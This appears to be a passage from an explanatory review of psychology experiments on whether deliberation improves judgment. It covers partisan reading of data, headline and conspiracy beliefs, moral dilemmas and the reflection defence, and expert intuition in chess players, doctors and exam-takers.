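At first the finding seemed to hold up. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) cited four successful replications in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, including one with 1,596 people by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves. They also knew of a failed replication, but that study had only 55 participants, and a guest post on Kahan's website, Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether it was a convincing replication.

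Connor and his co-authors only partly replicated the original result. They replaced the gun ban with stricter entry checks on immigrants and asked whether the checks reduced radicalization. Their 746 participants, mostly British, tended to do better when the right answer suited their politics, but this advantage was no larger among the more numerate. The test was fairly weak, because they had planned for 1,600 people and their numeracy questions were easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7. Everyone had spent about ten minutes researching medical treatments or immigration policy online before seeing the table. Only 43% then interpreted the table correctly, about the same as in the original experiment, but without a group that skipped the research, nobody can tell whether it helped.

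*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, was a much larger study. The researchers published their plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards. The study had 3,000 participants and did not find that numeracy generally increased the effect of politics, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024). Yu and Opfer did not find this in their own planned analysis of 1,000 Americans either.

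Kahan and Peters had suggested that replications might fail because they used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed this objection by recruiting 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Participants saw the same numbers as in the original study, presented as results about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

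People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by almost the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the topic of the original study, less numerate people did 19 points better when the right answer suited their politics, while more numerate people did only 2 points better. The original study found the opposite pattern, but the difference between the two groups' gains here was not statistically significant.

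*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) also did not find motivated numeracy in two British experiments on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. The table summarizes these studies.

| Study | Participants | More accurate when the answer suited their politics? | Larger effect among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Yes | Yes |
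| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Yes | No |
| *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* | 3,000 | Yes | Not in general |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 and 1,004 | Yes | No |

Among earlier attempts, Stagnaro and his co-authors count one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. There is therefore little support for the idea that numeracy makes people more partisan. The simpler finding that politics affects how people read data is well supported, though it has exceptions. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no real difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read similar tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

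In their second experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues made the problem easier by showing people the same table again with the percentages filled in. Among people with strongly authoritarian right-wing views, 64% gave the right answer at first when the table linked prayer rooms to more extremism, but only 31% did when it linked them to less. Once they saw the percentages, these figures were 64% and 62%. In the first experiment, explaining how to calculate the percentages had helped much less. These groups were small, and some people may have improved just from seeing the problem twice. But if people were determined to reach the conclusion they liked, seeing the percentages should not have helped this much. It looks as though many people rely on their politics when working out the answer is too much trouble.

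### Thinking twice about a headline

Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested what happens when the same person thinks for longer, which these comparisons between more and less numerate people do not show. Their study included 1,635 Americans, 1,012 of whom judged political headlines. Each person saw 16 headlines taken from social media, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party, and decided whether each one accurately described something that had happened.

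Some people answered once, taking as long as they liked. The others used the two-response procedure, giving a quick answer and then a considered one. For the quick answer, they had 7 seconds and had to remember a pattern of dots. The table shows what each account predicts will happen to people's belief in the headlines when they think again, and what did happen.

| | False, favours own party | True, favours own party | False, favours other party | True, favours other party |
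|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy reasoning predicts | Falls | No change | Falls | No change |
| Motivated reasoning predicts | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Result | Fell | No change | Fell | No change |

When people reconsidered, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more sceptical. The estimates imply that the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third. For example, if 30% of people believed a false headline at first, about 23% would still believe it after thinking again. The other 623 participants, who judged headlines with no political slant, also improved.

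People were more likely to believe headlines that favoured their own party than other headlines, and the estimated gap was almost exactly the same after deliberation as before. Given the margin of error, deliberation could have widened or narrowed the gap by up to about 4 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

People who answered only once, with plenty of time, were more likely than those who had to hurry to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. This gives even less support to the motivated account, which predicts that people use extra time to find reasons to reject unwelcome news. People who reconsidered after a quick first answer improved less on headlines favouring the other party, apparently because they stuck to what they had already said. The two-response procedure may therefore understate how much deliberation helps with unwelcome news.

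The participants were online workers who rarely believed false headlines in the first place. People who regularly share false stories might use extra time differently. Bago and colleagues suggest recruiting them through social media advertisements.

### Hurried calculations and conspiracy theories

Sultan and colleagues found that time pressure makes people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. An earlier Swedish experiment, one of the three that Stagnaro and colleagues count as mixed, tested whether time pressure makes people more partisan when they read tables of numbers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,211 people to a limit of 45 seconds per table or to no limit. People typically took 32 seconds with the limit and 56 without it.

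One table showed that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees. People who identified more as Swedes than as world citizens were 14 points less likely to read it correctly than those who identified more as world citizens. Another table showed that companies with gender quotas had performed worse, and people who valued equality above free choice were 13 points less likely to read it correctly than those with the opposite priority.

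Time pressure made people less accurate on both tables, but it did not detectably change either political gap. If anything, the gaps were slightly smaller under pressure, as the motivated account predicts. Higher numeracy was associated with a smaller political gap on refugees and a larger one on quotas.

In both experiments that varied people's time to think, more time made them more accurate without clearly making them more or less partisan. This supports Pennycook and Rand's claim that people often get political facts wrong because they haven't thought enough. But the political gaps remained even when people had unlimited time, so a lack of time can't fully explain them.

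Deliberation is less reliable against conspiracy theories. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022) reports two experiments in which people judged conspiracist and ordinary explanations of events. Deliberation had no effect in the experiment on well-known theories (1,028 participants). In the experiment on little-known theories (1,000 participants), it made beliefs more accurate, but only among people who were already strongly inclined towards or against conspiracy theories.

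A likely reason for the difference is that people already have an opinion about a famous theory, and thinking again mostly reminds them of it. The improvement among people strongly drawn to conspiracy theories is hard to reconcile with the motivated account, which predicts that they would use the time to defend such theories. But it is unclear why people moderately drawn to them didn't benefit, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

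### More accurate and more partisan

The best evidence that analytical thinking and partisan bias go together comes from *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments. In these, 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether headlines were true, and they were right about 68% of the time. Those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the researchers used to measure analytical thinking, were better at telling true headlines from false ones and a little more inclined to call any headline false. But they also showed a stronger partisan bias, meaning that their judgments depended more on whether a headline suited their politics.

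These findings may seem contradictory, but the same person can be both more accurate and more partisan. The following made-up numbers compare two people who each see equal numbers of true and false headlines from each side:

| Share of headlines believed | True, own party | False, own party | True, other party | False, other party | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less analytical person | 70% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 65% |
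| More analytical person | 85% | 30% | 70% | 15% | 77.5% |

In this example, the more analytical person is better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever party they favour, with a *d′* of 1.56 instead of 0.78. This person also has a larger partisan gap, believing 15 percentage points more of their own party's headlines than of the other party's, compared with 10 points for the less analytical person. The more analytical person still believes fewer false headlines, including those that favour their own party.

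*Educated but easily fooled?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the analysis, attributes the stronger bias to analytical reasoning working against people by protecting their beliefs. The data don't establish this, because they compare different people instead of the same people thinking more and less. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test may also follow politics more closely, so they may know more about what each party has done and recognize more quickly which side a headline favours. This could make their judgments more partisan even if they answered instantly.

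The experiment by Bago and colleagues gives some support to this possibility. People with high scores on the test were already better at telling true headlines from false ones when they answered in a hurry, although their advantage grew when they had time to think. So part of that advantage does not depend on deliberating at that moment. The experiment also found no sign that high scorers became more partisan when they thought for longer.

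Even the correlation may not hold everywhere. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the United Kingdom and found that people favoured information that suited them, on political and non-political topics alike. Cognitive reflection scores were only weakly related to this bias, though on political topics the evidence leaned towards more reflective people being less biased. Results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive. The American analysis is far larger, but it covers only one country, which has two dominant parties.

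### When prior beliefs look like motives

People can also judge political claims differently because they started with different beliefs, even if none of them cares which side is right. Suppose a headline reports that a governor took a bribe, and such headlines are three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. Someone who had put the chance of bribery at 50% should raise it to 75%, and someone who had put it at 10% should raise it to 25%. The first person would call the headline true and the second would call it false, although both gave the headline the same weight. An experimenter who knew how they voted but not what they had believed beforehand might conclude that they were defending their parties.

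Yu and Opfer found signs of this in their number tables. Before showing people the data, they asked whether gun control was likely to increase or decrease crime, or whether a new skin cream was likely to increase or decrease rashes. When they sorted people by these expectations instead of by politics, numeracy helped people more if the data agreed with what they had expected. This was true even for the skin cream, where hardly anyone can have had a political reason to defend a view. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the evidence is only suggestive. People's politics also correlated only weakly (0.24) with their views on gun control.

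Stagnaro and colleagues also controlled for people's prior beliefs and found that these explained little of the political gap. The advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Group loyalty therefore probably has some effect of its own, though a short questionnaire can't capture everything a person believes about taxes or the police.

Relying on prior beliefs is a mistake in the number-table experiments, whatever the motive, because the question is what the numbers show, not what is true of the world, as Gustafsson and colleagues point out. Those beliefs may also come from motivated reasoning, for instance if a person has spent years reading only news that flatters their party. With headlines, however, it is sensible to use what one already knows to judge whether a story is plausible. Someone who thinks longer about a headline may use more of that knowledge,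 which will help if the knowledge is sound. If they have been misinformed, thinking longer may make their judgment worse, even when they sincerely want to get the answer right.

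## Whether reflection changes moral verdicts

Researchers can check whether a headline is true, but they have no answer key for moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Even a person who cares only about consequences may not know which answer to give. As Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) point out in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley might fail to stop it, and it might weaken the general norm against killing.

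Psychologists study whether people change their verdicts when they think for longer, whether they judge similar cases alike, and whether irrelevant details sway them. The last is a better test than whether verdicts change, since a changed verdict may be worse. If people judge a case more harshly because of the case they read just before it, some of them would have given a different verdict had the order been reversed. Careful thought ought to protect people from such order effects.

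### Killing one person to save five

In one well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can hit a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept hitting the switch but not pushing.

Joshua Greene, one of the psychologists behind the cooperation experiments, explains the difference with a dual-process account. On this account, few people override the strong emotional reaction they have to the thought of pushing someone to their death, but the thought of hitting a switch provokes a weaker reaction, so more people decide by the number of lives. Psychologists call the answer that saves more people utilitarian, and the refusal to do harm deontological, because it rests on duties and rights. Greene's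 account predicts that people will give more utilitarian answers when they deliberate and fewer when they can't.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the account, describes an early test by Greene and his colleagues. People judged dilemmas like the footbridge while digits scrolled across the screen, and some also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers, as Greene had predicted.

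But response times can be misleading, because people also tend to be slow to give an answer that is unusual for them. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay allowed for this in a 2017 meta-analysis of 26 data sets. They estimated how inclined each person was to give utilitarian answers and how strongly each dilemma discouraged such answers, then compared response times at the point where a person was equally likely to answer either way. At that point, utilitarian answers took no longer than deontological ones.

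In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys used the two-response paradigm on moral dilemmas and found that most people whose considered answer was utilitarian had already given that answer under time pressure and mental load. Greene now accepts that neither utilitarian nor deontological answers are reliably faster. He still thinks that different processes produce them and that the one behind deontological answers is more emotional. Part of his evidence is that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have weaker emotional reactions and give utilitarian answers far more often. He may well be right about the processes, but that doesn't show that thinking for longer makes healthy people more utilitarian.

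The broadest test of that prediction is Rehren's meta-analysis, *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024), which covers 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some researchers encouraged deliberation by telling people to think carefully or making them wait, while others hindered it with deadlines, memory tasks or fatigue. People gave slightly more utilitarian answers when they were better able to deliberate, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), just short of statistical significance. On a dilemma that divides people evenly, an effect of that size would change the answers of two or three people in every hundred. Small studies with contrary results also seemed to be missing from the published work, and a standard correction for this changed the estimate to −0.02.

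Greene has argued that only dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is direct and physical, are a fair test, but the effect was 0.03 in studies that used only such dilemmas. A better objection is that many of the experiments may have failed to change how much people deliberated. In studies where researchers had checked for this change, usually by comparing response times, and found it, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant. It was not reliably larger than in the other studies, so at most this suggests a small effect. In one of the biggest experiments, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016), people gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay. This difference was in the opposite of the predicted direction and was not significant.

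Comparisons between people also offer some support for Greene's view, but the evidence is mixed. Patil and colleagues (2021) found that people who reasoned better tended to give more utilitarian answers, but Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no relation between intelligence and utilitarian answers in three studies with 675 participants (a correlation of −0.02).

Standard dilemmas also mix up several motives. Someone who refuses to push may be following a norm against killing or may just prefer not to act. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) measured these motives separately. Thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences, which is nearly the opposite of what Greene's account predicts.

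Deliberation seems to matter more when moral behaviour has a clear purpose. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by letting the other down, and could then punish each other. Under time pressure, they punished less often in ways that promote cooperation and more often regardless of what the other player had done. Indiscriminate punishment gives nobody a reason to cooperate, so the hurried players were worse at using punishment to encourage cooperation.

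### Condemning an act without being able to say why

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that deliberation produces many moral verdicts. In his social intuitionist model, people react to an act with an immediate feeling, such as disgust, and reason mostly afterwards, to support the verdict they have already reached. The model is "social" because Haidt thinks people often change each other's minds by talking but seldom change their own by reflecting alone.

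Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people stand by a verdict while admitting that they can't defend it. He and his colleagues told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of participants said this was OK. The experimenter then challenged the others' reasons, for example by pointing out that nobody had been harmed. By the end, 32% said it was OK. If nobody switched the other way, only 15% of those who had condemned the act changed their minds.

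Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, reply that participants did have a good reason, the risk of harm. Drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that no harm would result, so the experimenter's reply that none did doesn't address the risk they took. Many people may also not have believed the story. In an earlier study by Edward Royzman and colleagues, most participants refused to accept that the siblings' relationship had not suffered.

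To test their explanation, Stanley and his co-authors asked 238 people about two similar stories, one about first cousins who have sex and one about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of human flesh. People who saw a greater risk of harm judged the act more wrong (correlations of 0.64 and 0.42). This could be rationalization, since someone who already condemns an act may exaggerate its dangers. In the next experiment, with 205 people, disgust predicted condemnation better (0.80 and 0.71) than perceived risk did (0.61 and 0.57), as Haidt would expect.

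A later experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed what people thought about. When they drew attention to harms that could have happened, people judged the acts more severely. People's verdicts therefore respond to at least one relevant reason, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they express only disgust. But the experiment doesn't show that people had this reason in mind when they first condemned Julie and Mark.

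### Reading the reasons on the other side

In the interviews about Julie and Mark, an experimenter argued against people's verdicts. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, instead gave people reasons to read. Participants first chose between two options in a moral dilemma. Some then read only reasons for the option they had chosen, some only reasons for the other option, and some both. They all then chose again.

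People who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small. In all three groups, people kept their decision more often than they changed it, and the first decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did. People also rated the reasons for their own choice as better than those against it, regardless of how they said they had made it.

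Stanley and his co-authors see these ratings as a sign of motivated reasoning. They may be partly right, but someone who chose an option because the reasons for it seemed stronger will naturally rate those reasons more highly. Many participants may also have thought of the opposing reasons before they first chose, so reading them gave little cause to change. The experiment shows that a list of reasons seldom changes a moral decision, but it doesn't show that people would ignore a good argument that was new to them.

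People's moral opinions are not necessarily firmly fixed. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people argued for the opposite of a moral opinion they had just given, because they mistook the opposite opinion for their own.

### The reflection defence

Philosophers often test a theory by asking what people would say about an imaginary case. Over the past two decades, experimental philosophers have put such cases to ordinary people and found that their answers vary with culture, wording and the order of presentation. Some philosophers reply that only careful judgments count and that these surveys collect snap answers. This reply, known as the reflection defence, assumes that people who thought harder would give answers closer to those of philosophers.

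Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested that assumption with four cases on which most philosophers agree:

- Wanda reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Philosophers say that she doesn't know the time.
- Kate has learned that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but her mind goes blank in an exam and she writes the date without conviction. Philosophers generally hold that she can't know the date unless she believes it.
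- The head of a film studio adopts a profitable policy without caring that it will also make the films better or worse. Whether he knew it would do so shouldn't depend on which it was.
- John has heard of Gödel only as the man who proved a famous theorem, but Gödel in fact stole the proof from a friend. Philosophers say that John's use of the name "Gödel" still refers to the thief.

The researchers randomly assigned people to answer normally or under a condition meant to make them reflect. Some had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, about twice as long as it took to read the story at a leisurely pace. Others expected double pay for the right answer, knew they would have to explain their answer, or solved a mathematical puzzle first.

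| Case | Participants | Did encouraging reflection change answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | 179 | No |
| Stopped clock again, with only the pay and explanation conditions | 264 | Yes, away from the philosophers' answer |
| Exam | 385 | No |
| Film studio | 701 | No |
| Gödel | 274 | No |

In separate comparisons with the normal condition in the second experiment, only the promise of double pay made a significant difference. That result may be chance, since double pay had seemed to have the opposite effect in the first experiment. People who answered slowly gave much the same answers as people who answered fast, and those who said they enjoyed analytical thinking gave much the same answers as those who didn't.

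The experiments could have missed small effects, but small effects would not be enough to support the defence. In the exam case, more than 80% of people in the normal condition said Kate knew the date, while only about 30% of those asked about her belief said she believed it. Reflection would have to change many answers to bring these people into line with philosophers. The researchers also didn't independently check whether people had reflected more, which is a more serious worry. Kneer and colleagues reply that studies using several other methods, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, have also found little support for the defence.

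They suggest that reflection changes answers to problems like the bat and ball because people who get them wrong are wrong by their own standards. Checking the sum shows that 10 cents was wrong, but someone who thinks that Wanda knows the time has no such check, so further thought mostly supplies reasons for the original answer. That seems plausible and may apply to many moral verdicts too, although the four cases all asked about knowledge, belief or language rather than morality.

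### Philosophers and the order of the questions

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and other academics to test whether training in philosophy, combined with reflection, protects people from irrelevant influences. Rehren counts 2,686 participants in the study, nearly a fifth of everyone in the meta-analysis.

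To test for order effects, they varied the order of trolley cases. People tend to judge hitting a switch to divert the trolley more harshly when they have just considered pushing someone in front of it. To test for framing effects, they adapted Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option when it is described as saving 200 people, but prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as letting 400 die.

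Both effects were substantial among the philosophers and no smaller than among the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and different ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they had already held a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

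This is stronger evidence against reflection than a failure to change people's minds would be. A philosopher who still refuses to push after a minute's thought may be right. But 200 survivors out of 600 is the same outcome as 400 deaths, so an answer that depends on the description is a mistake by almost any moral theory.

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), the philosopher Joshua May argues that critics draw too broad a conclusion from such results. He says that a general attack on moral judgment must identify an influence that is both morally irrelevant and powerful. The order in which cases are presented is irrelevant, but May cites a meta-analysis which suggests that it leaves the great majority of moral beliefs unchanged. Whether someone caused harm on purpose strongly influences people's verdicts, but it is morally relevant. May's argument is a good reason not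 to dismiss moral judgment altogether, though it does not show that deliberation removes the order effects that do occur.

### Minutes and months

May also objects to treating quick verdicts as unreasoned. People watching the start of a film work out that two sad, angry characters are a couple who have just had a fight, without consciously reasoning through it. In the same way, they take account of how much harm an act caused and whether it was intentional before they can explain doing so. If so, people's failure to explain a verdict is weak evidence that they reached it without reasoning. Deliberation may then add little because much of the reasoning has already happened.

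There is some evidence that conscious deliberation makes people more responsive to good arguments. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of Julie and Mark. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had extra time to think before judging. This is encouraging, because deliberation helped people respond to the quality of an argument and not just to its conclusion. But the result comes from a single experiment, and researchers have had trouble replicating another finding from the same paper, that solving the Cognitive Reflection Test first makes people more utilitarian.

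Defenders of moral reflection can also say that a few minutes in an experiment are nothing like months of argument. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has in mind a dialogue in which a questioner varies the examples, draws out the implications of each answer and offers other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues accept that they did not test this kind of reflection. But they doubt that philosophers usually reflect this way before judging a case, since most seem to judge first and compare cases later.

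People may still change their minds by comparing cases later. May imagines someone who objects to harming pets but not to factory farming, mainly because pets are cute. Once the person notices this, they have a reason to revise one view or the other. But they might first need to hear the objection several times and try unsuccessfully to find a better distinction, which would take longer than a 60-second delay.

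Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study poses a problem for this defence. Many of the philosophers in it had spent years on arguments of this kind, yet that had not made them less prone to order and framing effects. Those years may have changed their views on eating meat or giving to charity, but the study measured only their responses to a few short stories.

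## Experienced judges and second thoughts

A chess player who overlooks a threat usually finds out a move or two later, feedback that a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case may never get. After years of such feedback, people's first answers may be so good that deliberation improves them little. Psychologists have tested this on chess players and doctors, among others.

### When an expert's first answer deserves trust

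Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works well. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which the expert sees something familiar in the situation and recalls the answer. This can work only if certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and if the expert has had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

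Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building about to collapse probably gives some warning, and a commander who misses it soon learns of the mistake. Klein and his co-workers found that most commanders under time pressure considered only one plan, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved to another only if they couldn't fix the first. So even this well-known example of intuition includes a short deliberate check.

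Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts for about 15 years and found that the experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, but nobody can say how. Feedback on such forecasts also comes late and is hard to interpret. Thinking harder doesn't help if there are no reliable signs to find. The problem is the long range, not politics itself, since Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments and found people who were reliably better than others at predicting events up to about a year ahead.

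Prompt feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands and infected them, which made his hunches seem accurate.

Experts can't rely on their confidence, either. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so a little flimsy evidence that all points one way can make people very confident. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt certain he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt certain after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in a similar one. For example, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but bad at spotting fraud.

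These conditions help us judge whether an expert's first answer is likely to be good, but not whether a second answer would be better. This is easy to test in chess, because computers now play much better than any human and can score both answers.

### Chess players who think again

In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave tournament players chess problems that had a clear best move. The players could think for five minutes, and a computer scored both the first move they considered and the one they finally chose. The stronger players' first moves were better than the weaker players'. But stronger and weaker players improved on their first moves by thinking longer, on both easy and difficult problems.

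Later work suggests that the best players may gain less from extra time. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), 34 players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others they might play, and four minutes to settle on a final choice. Players just below master level chose better moves with the extra time, but the masters didn't. The experiment included only ten masters and four positions, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

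In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same positions to 92 weaker players from the German chess association. Two positions were tactical, meaning the best move brings a concrete advantage that a player can work out. The other two were strategic and called for a long-term plan. The table shows how grandmasters' ratings of the moves changed, on a scale from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

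| | Move after 15 seconds | Move after thinking longer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical positions | 2.22 | 3.11 | 0.89 |
| Strategic positions | 2.41 | 2.75 | 0.34 |
| All positions | 2.32 | 2.93 | 0.61 |

Players also kept their first move less often in tactical positions (28%, against 47% in strategic ones). Raab and colleagues nevertheless conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, and report that a further analysis of the differences found nothing significant. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ratings, which rose by more than half a point on average. A chess program's evaluations of the moves improved as well. Even after four minutes, though, players found the best move only 13% of the time, up from 7%.

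A top chess player seems to rely mostly on recognition. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that one leading grandmaster played only slightly below his usual strength when he faced about half a dozen grandmasters at once, with far less time for each move. But a slight loss of strength can matter a lot between players of similar ability.

A study of about 200 million online chess moves, which Silicon Canals mentions, found that players did better when they had more time available, and masters sometimes gained more than less experienced players did. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes an analysis of professional tournaments in which faster moves were better on average, even when a computer rated the positions equally difficult. The headline doesn't follow from this, because the players probably took longest over positions that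 they personally found confusing.

### Doctors who reconsider a diagnosis

Doctors often recognize a disease as quickly as a chess master recognizes a good move. To help them catch mistakes, Silvia Mamede and colleagues developed a procedure called deliberate reflection, which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out:

1. The doctor reads the case and gives a diagnosis.
2. The doctor lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any that should be present but are missing.
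3. The doctor names other possible diagnoses and does the same for each.
4. The doctor chooses a final diagnosis.

Two reviews rank reflection among the most effective and consistent ways of improving diagnosis by changing how doctors think, but the results of individual trials vary. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which reflection helped hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) to overcome availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily, such as a disease one has just seen. In another experiment, deliberating made residents more accurate on complex cases but medical students less accurate. The review adds that the residents may have benefited just from having more time.

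Two other trials with students had contrary results. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose fictional patients either from first impressions or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version made them more accurate.

In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) did find a benefit from reflection. They showed 61 final-year students in Brazil 12 photographs of skin conditions and gave them 30 seconds to diagnose each one. For the next three and a half minutes, some students reflected on their diagnosis while the others looked for medical terms in a crossword. All then gave a final diagnosis. The students who had reflected got 49.7% right, compared with 38.4% for the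 others.

About half of that gap existed from the start, because the reflection group's initial diagnoses were somewhat more accurate (46.0% against 40.5%). Reflection raised accuracy by 3.8 points, while the crossword group's accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The difference between these changes was statistically significant but amounted to less than one photograph out of 12. The researchers also assigned whole classes to alternating conditions instead of randomly assigning individual students.

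The difference between the groups was clear only on the six easier photographs, where the students who had reflected got 77% right and the others 60%. On the six harder ones, the scores were 23% and 17%, not a significant difference. A student who has never learned what pemphigus looks like is unlikely to diagnose it by listing the features of a rash. Reflection didn't prevent overconfidence either. On the harder photographs, the students who had reflected rated their confidence at 59% but got only 23% right.

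A trial that Geoffrey Norman and colleagues published in 2014 also suggests that lack of knowledge is a bigger problem than haste. They asked 204 residents to diagnose cases, telling some to be quick and others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case, but both groups got about 45% right. This suggests that the hurried residents would not have caught most of their mistakes by slowing down a little. It isn't evidence against structured reflection, because an instruction to be careful is much vaguer than Mamede's procedure.

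### Changing an answer in an exam

Students often tell one another to stick with their first answer in a multiple-choice exam. In 2005, Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller tested this advice by studying eraser marks on 1,561 psychology exams. They found that 51% of the changes were from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. Nearly all the rest were from one wrong answer to another. Students therefore gained a net total of about 26 correct answers for every 100 changes.

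Kruger and his co-authors call the belief in sticking with one's first answer the first-instinct fallacy, and they trace it partly to regret. People blame themselves more for changing a right answer than for keeping a wrong one, so they remember the bad changes better, even though good changes are twice as common.

Students changed only the answers they had come to doubt, so the exams don't show that they should change more of them. They might have done worse by changing others. Some may also have changed an answer because a later question reminded them of something, in which case they were helped by new information and not only by further thought. But the advice never to change an answer is clearly bad. It also fits poorly with the two-response experiments, in which people who changed their answers after deliberating corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

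### First impressions of strangers

People also trust their first instincts about strangers. In a survey for *Intuitive Judgments of Strangers Are More Popular but Not More Accurate* (2026), 401 adults said they preferred to judge strangers by gut feeling and were more confident in those judgments than in considered ones. But they thought other people's gut feelings were more prone to error than those people's considered judgments.

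The researchers then ran an experiment in Who Knows, a quiz app whose users watch short videos of strangers introducing themselves and answer questions about them, such as how much the person likes children or whether they know the capital of Estonia. In each round, the app randomly told users to answer either from the gut or with the head. The researchers had predicted that gut answers would be more accurate. Across 21,739 judgments by 380 people, there was no difference in accuracy, and the margin of error rules out a gap of more than about two percentage points in either direction.

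Users took only 2.3 seconds longer on average when they answered with the head, so the experiment provides little evidence about prolonged thought. A short video may also contain very few clues about whether someone knows European capitals. Users learned which answers were right after each round, but two-thirds of those who later stated a preference still said they had preferred answering with the gut.

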